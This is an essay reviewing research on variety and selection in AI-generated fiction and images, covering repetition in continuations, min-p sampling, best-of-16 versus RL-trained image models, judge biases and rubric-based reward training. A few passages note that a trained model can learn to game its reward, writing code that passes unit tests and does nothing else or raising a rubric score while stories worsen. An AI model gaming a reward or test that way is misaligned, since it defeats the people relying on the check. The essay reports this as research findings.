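*Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) measured repetition in plots. In one example, GPT-4 wrote 100 continuations of Kafka's very short story "Give It Up!", in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In GPT-4's continuations, the policeman directed him to the second left 50 times and the second right 18 times, and a bakery served as a landmark 16 times. None resembled Kafka's ending, but the true rate of such endings could still be as high as about 3%, so a thousand draws might contain anywhere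 from none to about thirty.

To measure this more generally, the researchers took 100 human stories and plot summaries, along with AI stories written from the same prompts, and cut them into short segments. At each break, they had a model continue the story 20 times and counted how often the next events in the original appeared in the continuations. Events from the AI stories appeared repeatedly, while events from the human ones rarely did. Four people also rated how surprising each segment of nine AI stories was, and their average rating had a correlation of 0.55 with this measure.

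Switching models may not solve the problem. GPT-4 repeated the plots of Llama 3's stories almost as often as Llama 3 did. Human and AI stories were more than 6 points apart on the researchers' scale, and using a different model to write the continuations narrowed the gap by only 0.6 to 1.6 points.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because Xu and colleagues compared each human story with a model's continuations and not with other people's. A hundred people finishing Kafka's story might also send the man left at the bakery fairly often. GPT-4 and Llama 3 are old models, too. But the measure does capture how often a new draw from the model contains something that earlier draws did not, which is what matters for generate-and-test.

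*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) reached a more favourable result. It found AI-generated fiction less internally homogeneous than highly regarded human novels, with only weak differences in vocabulary between the two groups. The process that generated the AI texts included invented author biographies, whereas Xu and colleagues gave a model the same opening repeatedly. The two studies also measured different things, so both may be right. If so, varied prompts can produce varied fiction from a model that repeats itself on any single prompt.

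Wilkens also summarises earlier findings of sameness, including a comparison of 5,760 poems by GPT models with 3,874 human ones. The AI poems repeatedly used rhyme, four-line stanzas, iambic metre and the word "we". All four suit a wedding, which is another reason to expect a thousand AI wedding poems to be similar.

### Asking for different kinds of candidate

If the prompt is the main source of variety, a program can change the prompt for each draw. Wong (2026), in *Mitigating Post-Training Effects on Generative Diversity in Language Models*, describes a method of this kind called SimpleStrat, a form of stratified prompting. It has three steps:

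1. The model proposes questions that divide the possible answers into groups. For the request "Name a U.S. state", one question is whether the state lies east or west of the Mississippi.
2. The model estimates what share of the answers falls in each group.
3. For each draw, a program picks a combination of groups at random, in those proportions, and adds it to the prompt.

Without this help, models name California far too often. Asked 100 times for one of the Great Lakes at a temperature of 1.5, GPT-4o named Lake Huron once and never named Lake Ontario. SimpleStrat made the answers more varied at every temperature, but the share of correct answers fell by about 10%.

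Wong also tried the method on story plot outlines. At a temperature of zero, SimpleStrat's outlines were as varied as GPT-4o's ordinary outlines at a temperature of 1. But the quality checks covered only format and spelling, so we don't know whether the extra plots were worth reading. For the wedding poem, the questions might be whether it is funny or solemn, looks back or forward, and addresses the couple or the guests, which together give eight kinds of poem.

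Another approach adds the randomness before the model starts writing. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues found that adding random noise to a model's input produced varied results about as well as temperature did, and sometimes better. They tested this on small artificial tasks that imitate some features of creative work, such as finding new connections between items. How much the method helps with real poems is not yet known.

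More variety does not help if the judge can't use it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?*, had models predict which position a particular person would take in an online discussion, given that person's earlier comments. With ordinary sampling, four draws from Gemini 3.7 Flash contained only 1.29 different positions on average, and the right one was among them 34% of the time. With Verbalized Sampling, in which the model lists several different answers and gives each a probability, that figure rose to 73%.

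When the right position was on the list, however, the model picked it only 35% of the time, not much better than choosing one of four at random. Overall, it was right in about 25% of cases, while a method that looked for agreement among similar draws was right in about 27%. The wedding poem, though artistic, poses a similar difficulty because the model has to guess what one particular couple would like. If the couple choose from the varied list themselves, the model doesn't have to guess.

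Quality-diversity search builds that idea into the selection step. The user defines a grid of categories, such as four tones by five subjects, and the program keeps the best candidate so far in each cell. It then varies these to make new candidates. A solemn poem about the couple's grandparents competes only with others like it, so a judge that favors jokes can't fill the short list with funny poems. The couple read 20 poems that differ in ways they care about. The method still needs a judge to choose within each cell, and its results depend on how well the user chose the grid.

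Xu and colleagues tried a simpler way of selecting for novelty. They had GPT-4 write a story piece by piece, generating 100 versions of each piece and keeping the one with the least predictable events. The story scored 5.3 points higher on their measure than one written in a single pass, and they found it more interesting. Writing it took 2,000 times as many calls to the model, and it still scored 6.4 points below the human story for the same prompt on a finer version of the scale. This result comes from one story, and selecting only for surprise may also favor events that make no sense.

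### Min-p and the trouble with measuring variety

Min-p sampling takes less computation, because it changes only how the model draws each token. It discards every token whose probability is less than a chosen fraction of the most likely token's. If the most likely token has a probability of 8% and the fraction is one half, any token below 4% is discarded. The method is meant to let people use high temperatures for variety without getting nonsense. Nguyen and colleagues introduced it in 2024 in *Turning Up the Heat*. *Turning Up the Heat* reported better quality and diversity than other methods, and was one of the highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

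The evidence included human ratings of the quality and diversity of texts at three temperatures. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalyzed those ratings and reached a different conclusion. The original paper had compared min-p only with top-p, a common method that keeps the most likely tokens up to a set total probability. It had left out the scores for ordinary temperature sampling, which made up a third of the data.

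Schaeffer and colleagues then ran 12 tests, one for each combination of temperature, rival method and kind of score, in the setting meant to show min-p at its best. Min-p was ahead at the usual 5% significance level in five of them. A useless method would pass that level about 0.6 times in 12 tests by luck, so researchers who run many tests apply a stricter level to each. After that correction, min-p was significantly ahead in only one test, which compared its quality scores with those of ordinary sampling at a temperature of 3, where ordinary sampling tends to produce nonsense.

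Five results out of 12 are still more than chance would usually produce, and the correction is strict, so min-p may help in some settings. But the original paper claimed that min-p "consistently" scored higher "across all settings", based on a single test that pooled all the scores, including those from a setting that handicapped top-p. The participants' written comments didn't support the claim either, since more participants preferred ordinary sampling than preferred min-p.

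Nguyen and colleagues responded with a new human study that used complete stories and a different rubric. Min-p again came out ahead in some settings, but its scores there were lower than in other settings. A writer who can choose the temperature would have no reason to use the settings where min-p came out ahead.

The original paper's model-judged comparisons also had a best-of-N problem, because the researchers had tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for ordinary sampling. If every setting were equally good and the scores differed only by chance, the best of 20 settings would on average score 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of two 0.56. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave each method the same number of settings on a mathematics benchmark, min-p did about as well as the others.

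## Selecting images: correct content and good pictures

Someone who asks an image model for a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza might reject a picture because the laptop is on the right, which anyone can see, or because the picture is dull, which is a matter of taste. A judge that is good at finding one kind of fault can be poor at finding the other.

### Scoring content and scoring appeal

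In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet that image models would soon get complicated scenes right. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, a model would get ten tries at each of five prompts, such as a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Alexander would win if the model produced at least one image that was correct in every detail for three of the five prompts. This test is pass@10 with a person as the checker, and it ignores how well the images are drawn.

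A program can make the same check with an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object it recognises. GenEval, a common benchmark for image models, works this way. For the laptop and the pizza, the program would:

1. look for one laptop and one pizza, and fail the image if either is missing;
2. pass the contents of each box to a colour classifier;
3. compare the positions of the two boxes.

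A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, can check whether a picture matches its prompt. If the prompt describes a green laptop to the left of a pizza, the program sends the model separate questions about whether there is a laptop, whether it is green and whether it is left of the pizza. For each question, the program records the probability the model assigns to "yes". Using one question about the whole prompt takes less computation. An older model, CLIP, gives a single score for how well a picture matches a caption. Whitaker (2024) notes that the first DALL-E, an image model from OpenAI, used CLIP to choose the best of 256 candidates.

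The usual tool for judging appeal is a reward model trained on people's choices between pictures. PickScore is a well-known public example. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes two designs that the image company Krea tried for its own reward model. One gives each picture a score, and the other compares two pictures and selects the better one. The second can make more use of a language model's reasoning, but Krea chose the first because it takes less computation to run on large numbers of images and the order of the pictures cannot bias it.

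Some faults are hard to classify as either wrong content or poor picture quality. A hand with six fingers is a mistake even if the prompt doesn't specify five. Lee and colleagues trained a separate model to look for such errors because they found that general vision-language judges often miss them.

### Sixteen draws against one trained image

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared two ways of getting a correct picture: taking the best of 16 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model, and generating a single image from a copy of that model trained by reinforcement learning. Other researchers had trained the copy, using GenEval's detector to score its images, and had raised its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95.

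The test used 398 new prompts. Of these, 258 put objects that GenEval's detector can recognize into harder combinations, and 140 used everyday objects that it can't recognize. For each prompt, a vision-language model picked one of 16 images by answering a single yes-or-no question about each image. A detector and a different vision-language model then judged the result, and an image counted as correct only if both passed it. Bhatnagar fixed the picker, the number of images per prompt and the main test before generating any test images.

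| Images | Correct according to both judges |
|---|---|
| One from the base model | 41.2% |
| Best of 16, chosen by PickScore | 46.5% |
| Best of 16, chosen by CLIP | 47.2% |
| Best of 16, chosen by the vision-language model | 58.8% |
| Best of 16, chosen by a perfect picker | 75.6% |
| One from the trained model | 68.0% |
| Best of 16 from the trained model, chosen by the vision-language model | 77.8% |

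When the vision-language picker chose from 16 base-model images, its choice scored 9.3 points lower than a single image from the trained model (95% interval 5.7 to 12.8). Doubling the draws to 32 raised the base model's score only to 60.3%. A perfect picker, which finds a correct image whenever there is one, would have needed about 7.5 draws to match the trained model.

The vision-language model captured about half of the improvement a perfect picker would have made, and PickScore about 15%. PickScore may still be good at finding attractive pictures, but a score for appeal is an unreliable way to find a picture with the laptop on the left.

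### Two judges with opposite errors

The gap was smaller when three labellers, who did not know which model had made each image, judged images for all 398 prompts. In the first check, they judged 70.4% of the best-of-16 choices and 75.9% of the trained model's images correct, a gap of 5.5 points. In a second check with new images, the gap was 6.5 points.

On the images in the first check, the detector measured a gap of 10.8 points, while the vision-language judge gave best-of-16 a lead of 0.5 points. The table compares each judge's verdicts with the labellers'.

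| Judge | Correct images it passed: best-of-16 | Correct images it passed: trained model | Wrong images it passed: best-of-16 | Wrong images it passed: trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 78.9% | 89.7% | 13.6% | 9.4% |
| Vision-language model | 95.0% | 95.0% | 34.7% | 18.8% |

If a share a of the images is really correct, and a judge passes a share s of the correct images and f of the wrong ones, it will report

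measured share = a × s + (1 − a) × f

For the vision-language judge, this gives best-of-16 a pass rate of 0.704 × 0.950 + 0.296 × 0.347, or about 77.1%, and the trained model a pass rate of 0.759 × 0.950 + 0.241 × 0.188, or about 76.6%. The judge passes so many of the wrong best-of-16 images that the trained model's lead disappears.

A vision-language model had preferred each of these wrong images to 15 others, so they tend to be wrong in ways that such models overlook. Two other vision-language judges, one from a different family and one four times as large, made the same kind of mistake. Testing the judges on random images would not have revealed this.

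The detector's error probably comes from its similarity to the score used in training. It recognised more of the trained model's correct images than of the base model's, and the difference was largest for prompts with colours, where it used the same colour classifier as the training score. Replacing the classifier did not remove the imbalance, so the shared classifier is only part of the explanation. Bhatnagar recommends checking selected images by hand, or using a different kind of judge from both the picker and the training score.

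Checking by hand works well here because people agree about content. Two of the labellers agreed on 98 of 100 images, a kappa of 0.95, and another pair agreed on 93 of 100, a kappa of 0.84. The trained writers who judged prose reached a kappa of only 0.41. On some difficult prompts, the labellers disagreed about what counted as a given colour or how to count objects. They settled those cases by writing down rules, which would not work for a disagreement about whether a picture is beautiful.

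### Left, right and what the generator cannot draw

The gap varied greatly between prompts. Of the 398 prompts, 79 specified a position, such as one object to the left of another. On those, people found the trained model ahead by 36.7 points in the first check and 39.2 in the second. On the other 319, they found best-of-16 ahead by 2.2 and 1.6 points, differences that could easily be due to chance.

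The figure for all prompts is a weighted average of the two:

(79 × −36.7 + 319 × 2.2) / 398 ≈ −5.5

If half the prompts had specified a position, the same results would have given a gap of about 17 points. Any single number for the value of training or extra draws therefore depends heavily on the mix of prompts in the test.

The two groups also fail for different reasons. A better picker would help with most prompts, but prompts that specify a position need a better generator. In a further check, a labeller looked through up to eight base-model images per prompt for a correct one. For prompts without a position, three images were enough to match the trained model. For prompts with a position, the labeller found a correct image among the eight only 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time. Seeing one prompt's images in sequence may have made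 labellers more lenient towards the base model, but leniency would have raised its score, so it can't explain why the base model was 40 points behind.

Some prompts were close to impossible for the base model. With up to 128 tries per model, the trained model alone solved 20 prompts, and the base model alone solved three. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved half of the 20 but never got the rest right, including the green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

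Computing time also matters to the choice. Best-of-16 takes 28.7 seconds per prompt, against 1.75 seconds for one image from the trained model. Bhatnagar calculates that it takes about 134,000 prompts to recover every 1,000 hours of training on a graphics processor. The trained model reportedly took about 2,000 hours, so it would save time overall only after roughly 267,000 prompts, which is a small number for a popular website but far more than one designer will ever need.

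These results don't measure beauty. The two sets of images scored about equally on PickScore and another automatic aesthetic measure, but no person judged which looked better. Training also made the images more alike. By one measure, 32 images for the same prompt amounted to 4.3 clearly different ones from the base model and 3.1 from the trained model, so there is less to choose from when the content is right and the choice is only a matter of taste.

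### The AI look

Many image models produce pictures with bright lighting, waxy skin and heavily blurred backgrounds. Critics call this the "AI look", and Krea (2026) describes the default style as "polished, safe, and nice". *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes an earlier Krea write-up that attributes part of the look to the automatic scorers developers use to choose training pictures. Krea found that one popular scorer, LAION Aesthetics, strongly favoured women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images.

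Krea still considers such scorers useful for removing bad pictures, but problems arise when developers use them to find the best ones. Lee and colleagues point out that a quality filter can also mark down deliberate choices, such as motion blur that the photographer wanted. For the newer Krea 2 model, they used quality scores only to discard extremely poor images, never to favour high-scoring ones. The same policy would suit best-of-N, with the scorer removing failures and a person choosing from the rest.

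Krea sells image models that it advertises as free of the AI look, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. Its finding about LAION Aesthetics doesn't show that PickScore has the same biases, because the two scorers were trained on different data.

Krea's other explanation is that developers average incompatible tastes. Its example is one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawings. Suppose each gives their favourite style 9 out of 10 and the other style 3, and both give a glossy compromise 6.5. The photograph and the drawing each average 6, so a judge that predicts average ratings will choose the compromise, which neither user likes best.

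Comparisons don't solve the problem, because the two users disagree about every pair of these three pictures. Their choices cancel out, so a reward model trained on them would have no basis for ranking any picture above another. Krea writes that the merged preferences are "not biased enough to make either party happy".

Krea therefore trained its 2025 model, FLUX.1 Krea, towards one clear art direction. According to *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on Krea's write-up, fewer than a million carefully chosen pictures were enough for this stage. Mixing tastes had led back to simple symmetrical compositions and softened textures. Black Forest Labs, which developed the model with Krea, calls it "opinionated" in its announcement, *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*.

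*the rise of opinionated models* includes a small test in which the author had a language model describe three photographs, then gave the descriptions to FLUX.1 Krea and to OpenAI's image generator. For a photograph of a cat on a cabinet, OpenAI's picture followed the description more closely, but the author liked Krea's much better. One person's opinion of three photographs is thin evidence, but the design was sensible, because taste is easier to compare when the content is fixed. The author had first tried vague prompts, such as a portrait of a beautiful person, but the models drew such different things that their styles were hard to compare.

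A strong art direction pleases people who share that taste and disappoints others. By 2026 Krea had changed its approach. Lee and colleagues describe Krea 2 as a model for exploring many styles, and users steer it with words or reference pictures. They report that it ranks among the top ten on a public leaderboard of image models. The ranking shows that Krea 2 is competitive, but the leaderboard pools strangers' votes, so it measures the kind of average preference that Krea had argued against.

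### Learning one person's taste

Midjourney, another image company, lets each user train the generator on their own taste. According to Midjourney's *Personalization*, users choose between pairs of images, and a setting from 0 to 1,000 controls how strongly their preferences affect new pictures. They can also borrow another user's preferences. *Profiles and Moodboards*, which announced a faster version of personalization, says that 40 ratings are enough to start, that a profile should be fairly stable by 200, and that 2,000 will still improve it. Midjourney released an early test of version 8 in March 2026 with an unfinished default style, and urged people to use their own profiles at full strength.

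Gwern Branwen rated 5,445 pairs of images in about a week in 2024. The resulting profile helped counter Midjourney's usual look, but Gwern felt that the ratings after about the first 400 had achieved very little. Gwern's main complaint was that the images in each pair were too different. Someone who prefers an abstract painting to a photograph of a swimsuit model may dislike swimsuits, photographs or that particular pose, and the choice doesn't show which.

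Many of the choices were also easy to predict. If a model already gives one picture a probability p of winning, the information it expects to gain from the answer is, in bits,

H = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A choice between two equally likely options gives 1 bit of information, and one that the model can predict with 95% confidence gives 0.29, so asking about uncertain pairs would yield more than three times as much per rating. Gwern guesses that 50 well-chosen comparisons might do more than 1,500 of the existing ones. Nobody has tested that guess, and another user in the same discussion, who had ranked about 2,000 mostly poor images, thought the profile had captured their taste surprisingly well. Gwern's summary, *Midjourney Personalization Flaws*, still recommends the feature.

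Gwern also had to make a deliberate effort not to keep choosing the glossy, well-finished picture over the more original one, especially after many ratings in a long session. A tired rater may therefore train a personal profile toward the same look they wanted to escape.

Gwern also argues that developers are wrong to train models to win comparisons between single random images, because an artist who generates 100 images needs only the best one to be excellent. Suppose model A's pictures have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while model B's have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. In a comparison of single images, B wins about 67% of the time. If a perfect judge picks the best of 100 from each, A's best image has an expected quality of 2.51 and B's only 1.75. Training a model to make reliably pleasant pictures can therefore make it worse for people who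 generate many and choose carefully.

A user's past choices can also guide a general model without retraining. *ImageGem* (2025) shows an example in which a vision-language model ranked new images for a user based on the images that person had chosen before. Its ranking was closer to the user's actual choices than the rankings from two standard recommendation methods.

### Who chose the pictures in the AI art test

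In 2024, Alexander asked 11,000 people to sort fifty pictures into human art and AI images. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports a median score of 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Participants also named their favourite picture, and the two most popular were by AI, as were six of the top ten. Even among the 1,278 people who said they loathed AI art, the top two and half of the top ten were by AI.

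The evidence is weak for Alexander's conclusion that most people slightly preferred the AI art. The appendix lists 26 AI images and 24 human works. If origin had nothing to do with popularity, six or more of the top ten would be by AI about 42% of the time, and both of the top two about 27% of the time. As with the study of six short stories, thousands of votes can't make up for the small number of works.

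Alexander "has stacked the deck", according to Read Max, the journalist Max Read's newsletter. He had excluded AI images with garbled text, misshapen hands or the most recognisable AI styles. He had also left out most human art that was easy to identify as human, such as pictures with text or complicated poses. Participants were therefore comparing the most human-looking AI images with the human art that looked most like AI.

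This is a strong objection to treating 60% as a measure of how well people can spot AI pictures in general, and Alexander says much the same in his own account. It is weaker against the vote for favourites, because he hand-picked both the AI and the human pictures, and the human ones included works by Gauguin and Basquiat. Read objects to the kind of AI picture people like, though he does not dispute that they can like AI pictures or struggle to identify them. He calls the winning picture, a riverside café in an Impressionist style, "art for a dentist's office", and argues that image models produce kitsch because their developers design them to please.

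Read cites a study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in which readers preferred AI poems to human ones, partly because the AI poems were easier to understand. When explaining their guesses about authorship, participants wrote some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI ones. Whether being easier to understand counts in favour of the AI poems depends on whose taste is used to judge them.

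Two hobbyists, Jack Galler and Ryan Wise, made 17 of the 26 AI images, including the café. They chose which images to send, and Alexander then chose among the submissions. He was not always sure of his choices, and wrote of one of Wise's science-fiction pictures that he kept wondering whether some of the others were better. The test did not include random images from the same two people, so it can't show how much of the result came from the models, the prompts or the selection. The experiment with GPT-2's poems did compare random and selected outputs, and selection alone was enough to make the poems pass as human.

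Gwern describes spending hours generating dozens to hundreds of images for a single illustration. *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* tries to measure what the person contributes. A choice among four equally likely images adds log₂ 4 = 2 bits. For one illustration, Gwern counts at most 20 bits from up to ten rounds of choosing among four, 20 from the prompt, and 25 from personal ratings, a reference style and editing. The total is about 65 bits, compared with fewer than 10 for a blogger who types three words and takes the first result.

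By the same arithmetic, choosing one image from 1,000 adds about 10 bits. Five rounds of best-of-four add the same amount with only 20 images, if each round builds on the last choice. But bits measure only how far the choices narrow the result. Random choices would narrow it just as much without improving the picture.

It also matters who selects the images. Alexander especially liked one of the AI images, a ruined gateway, but a digital artist who tried an early version of the test thought it especially bad. She pointed out that its ornaments didn't resemble anything, even worn-down versions of real ornaments, and that its two columns differed for no reason she could see. She would not have chosen it for the test. In the full test, professional artists identified 66% of the pictures correctly, and those who also hated AI art identified 68%.

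## Training a model on judgements of taste

The artist who disliked the ruined gateway could explain why. Someone choosing among finished pictures can use such reasons only to reject a picture, but a developer can also turn them into a score and train the generator to make pictures that score higher, so that it produces fewer gateways like that one.

### A test and a rubric as rewards

Much of this training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often eight, and a reward function scores each one. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. Unlike best-of-N, which keeps only the top answer, GRPO uses every answer to update the model.

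For the sorting function, the reward can be the share of tests passed. For a story, developers often have a judge model mark it against a rubric, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The method fails when the judge gives every story in the group the same mark, because no story is then above average and the model learns nothing. Llama 3.3 gave all 100 AI stories top marks for creativity, so its marks would have been useless as a reward for creativity.

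Motwani and colleagues, whose small models picked their own best stories, worked out when a judge is good enough to learn from. Suppose the quality of a story runs from 0 to 1, and a judge chooses between two drafts. The expected gain over taking a single draft is

gain = μ × ν

where μ is the average difference in quality between two drafts, and ν is how far the judge's chance of choosing the better one exceeds one half, giving more weight to pairs that differ more. If two drafts differ by 0.2 on average and the judge is right 60% of the time, the gain is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. They also prove that, in an idealised version of the training, a small enough step improves the model's average story in proportion to this gain.

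A judge that helps with selection should therefore help with training too, at least at the start. But training changes the drafts, and the gain disappears if they become equally good or the judge can no longer tell them apart. The gain turns negative if the model learns to make mistakes that the judge rates highly.

### How a fixed rubric fails

Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories that score well on a fixed rubric. The training score rose steadily to near the maximum, but the stories' win rate against the untrained model's, with GPT-5.2 as referee, levelled off early at around 55 to 65%. The trained model also repeated phrases more often than the untrained one and sometimes put stray symbols in the middle of a sentence, which the judge evidently did not penalise.

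In another experiment, the researchers trained several copies of the model on one criterion each, such as plot coherence, for 200 steps. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. A more coherent plot probably makes a better story at first, but later the model may have to raise its score in ways that make the story worse in other respects, for example by explaining every event. Gao and colleagues also found that quality rose and then fell when they used reward models to choose among more and more candidates.

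A fixed set of unit tests can have this problem too, since a model can learn to write code that passes the tests and does nothing else. The programmer can then add a test for the case the model exploited. With stories, the problem is harder to notice because the score goes up and each story still looks competent.

### Adding one criterion at a time

Motwani and colleagues' remedy is to change the target before the model has time to exploit it. Their method, Rubric Curriculum RL, works as follows:

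1. The model writes eight stories for the same prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the untrained model compares every pair of stories on one criterion, which takes 28 comparisons.
3. Each story's reward on that criterion is the share of its seven rivals that it beats.
4. Every 100 steps, the program adds a new criterion. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.
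5. Training runs for 1,300 steps and 13 criteria, starting with whether the story follows the prompt and ending with originality.

Suppose training has reached the third criterion, character depth, after following the prompt and plot coherence. A story that beats six rivals on character, three on plot and four on following the prompt receives

1/2 × 6/7 + 1/4 × 3/7 + 1/4 × 4/7 ≈ 0.68

The average reward in a group is always one half, so the scores cannot all rise to the maximum as they do with marks. A story gets a higher reward only by beating others in its group.

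The table separates the effects of the two changes. It gives win rates against the untrained model on FictionBench, a story benchmark judged by GPT-5.2.

| How the judge scores stories | All criteria from the start | One new criterion at a time |
|---|---|---|
| A mark for each story | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Comparisons between stories | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Comparing stories accounts for most of the improvement. The gradual rubric adds four points, but an evaluation run uses only 40 pairs of stories, so this could easily be chance. The order of the criteria did not seem to matter. The planned order went from basic craft to style, but three random orders gave win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%. The gradual rubric did help preserve variety. The entropy of the model's word choices, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible words, stayed at 93% of its starting value, compared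 with 73% under the fixed rubric.

For answers to health questions, the pattern was reversed. Most of the improvement came from adding criteria gradually, even when the judge gave marks, and switching to comparisons added little. Motwani and colleagues point out that a judge can give reliable marks for criteria that are close to checkable, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects. Comparisons help most where a mark such as 0.7 has no clear meaning.

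Three professional annotators also preferred the trained model's stories. Each compared 500 pairs without knowing which model had written which story, and they chose the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.548, which is fairly high for fiction. The trained model's advantage was largest in overall preference and smallest in coherence, at 61.5%.

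This is good evidence that a model can improve its fiction using only its own judgements. It does not show that the fiction is good, because the annotators compared it only with stories from the untrained Qwen3-4B. That model is tiny by current standards, with about four billion parameters, and it beat the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in only 1.8% of FictionBench comparisons. Training raised that to 27.9%, so the untrained larger model still usually won. The annotators also never saw stories from the model trained on a fixed rubric, so the evidence that the new method is better than the old one comes only from model judges.

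Even the model judges did not all agree that the stories had improved. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2% of comparisons, but when it marked stories individually, their average score fell from 40.8 to 40.0 out of 100. But larger models did gain from the same training. The 14-billion-parameter model beat its untrained version 75.2% of the time.

### Learning a reward from expert prose

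A model that learns from its own judgements can't correct a preference that is wrong from the start. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such a preference in academic writing. They took a set of well-written papers, removed one section from each, such as the introduction, and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write a replacement of about the same length. Both models then acted as judges.

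When asked which version was better, the judges chose the model's section over the original author's between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judges used a rubric that GPT-5.6 generated for each paper, the model's section scored higher every time. Training a model on either the judges' choices or the rubric scores would push its writing further from the experts' style.

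The researchers took it for granted that the expert's version was better. That is reasonable for papers selected for their quality, though it would be riskier for fiction, where general readers often prefer AI prose. Their solution was to learn a rubric that reverses the judges' verdict:

1. Collect passages by expert writers, and have a model write a rival version of each.
2. Give another model general instructions for writing rubrics, and have a judge score both versions with the rubrics it produces.
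3. Show an optimiser model the cases where the expert lost, and have it revise the instructions to widen the expert's lead.
4. Train the writer on the resulting rubrics, then look for new differences between its work and the experts'.

The optimiser could have widened the experts' lead over GPT-5.6 by teaching the judge to spot superficial signs of AI writing, so its instructions were to look for real differences in quality. The first rubrics were checklists of the paper's claims and results, which rewarded sections that summarised the whole paper. The revised rubrics rewarded sections that left things out, were brief and kept to their purpose. There is some evidence that the revised rubrics measure quality. The experts' lead was 1.39 points for the best-written papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for poorly written ones, whereas a rubric that only detected AI text should have produced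 similar leads for all three.

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model. The table shows its scores on the learned rubrics, where the human originals score 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of academic papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Continuing a story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

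Qwen's lead over stronger models on the first two tasks means little, because only Qwen had trained on this kind of rubric. Its training on academic papers shows how much scores depend on which rubrics were used in training. After one round, it scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, higher than the human originals. But on new rubrics aimed at its remaining faults, its score fell from 10.4 before training to 7.0. A second round of training, which included the new rubrics, brought that score back to 10.4.

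Eight of the ten models in the comparison outscored the human authors on the fresh rubrics, so these rubrics were not a general measure of good writing either. They seem to describe what one model was doing badly at one moment. This is a reason to keep learning new rubrics, as the method does, and to be careful about treating any one of them as a standard.

In blind comparisons with the untrained model, the researchers preferred the trained model's work by 16 to 2 for paper sections and 19 to 1 for stories. These results are very unlikely to be luck, but the researchers had designed the method and knew what kind of prose it was meant to produce. They also did not compare the trained model's sections with the originals, which would have tested the score of 9.6 directly.

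The story model's style had drifted in ways that the rubric did not penalise. Li and colleagues then added a second reward, calculated by a program, for matching the surface features of the human text.

| Feature | Human authors | Before training | Rubric reward | Rubric and program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words in a sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.92 | 5.10 | 3.55 | 5.72 |
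| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

The program fixed much of the drift, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. It takes little compute and checks something a model judge overlooks, although a dull story can have sentences of average length. Total length also needed a limit, because without one models wrote paper sections two or three times as long as the originals and tended to score higher for it.

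Li and colleagues suggest that the industry's focus on code and mathematics may be making models worse at writing for people, but they did not test this. In January 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, conceded that the company had got the writing wrong in GPT-5.2. He said that it had limited capacity and had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, neglecting writing. His explanation concerns the company's priorities and does not settle whether training on code itself makes a model's prose worse.

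### Rewards from screenwriters and editors

Developers can also pay professionals for judgements. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba, started with more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations. Professional screenwriters had picked the better continuation in each pair but had not given reasons, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse each pair and pick the better one, then repeat this with the order swapped. They kept the analysis only if both picks matched the screenwriter's, which left about 1,400 examples.

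They trained a reward model to imitate these analyses. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reaching the right verdict, using the remaining human labels and further pairs on which several language models agreed. On 500 new pairs, the trained model agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. A reward model of the same size that output only a number agreed with them 54.1% of the time, barely better than guessing.

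Training with the better judge also produced a better writer. People compared stories from two versions of a 72-billion-parameter model whose training differed only in the reward model. They preferred the version trained with the reasoning judge 62.7% of the time. In a separate comparison on 300 prompts, that version beat Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.1% of the time and lost 25.4%, and the rest were ties. The judge disagreed with screenwriters on almost a third of pairs, so a reward does not have to be very accurate to be useful. The researchers acknowledge that the judge reflects the taste of the people who labelled the data. It must also have picked up some of the taste of the models that labelled other pairs.

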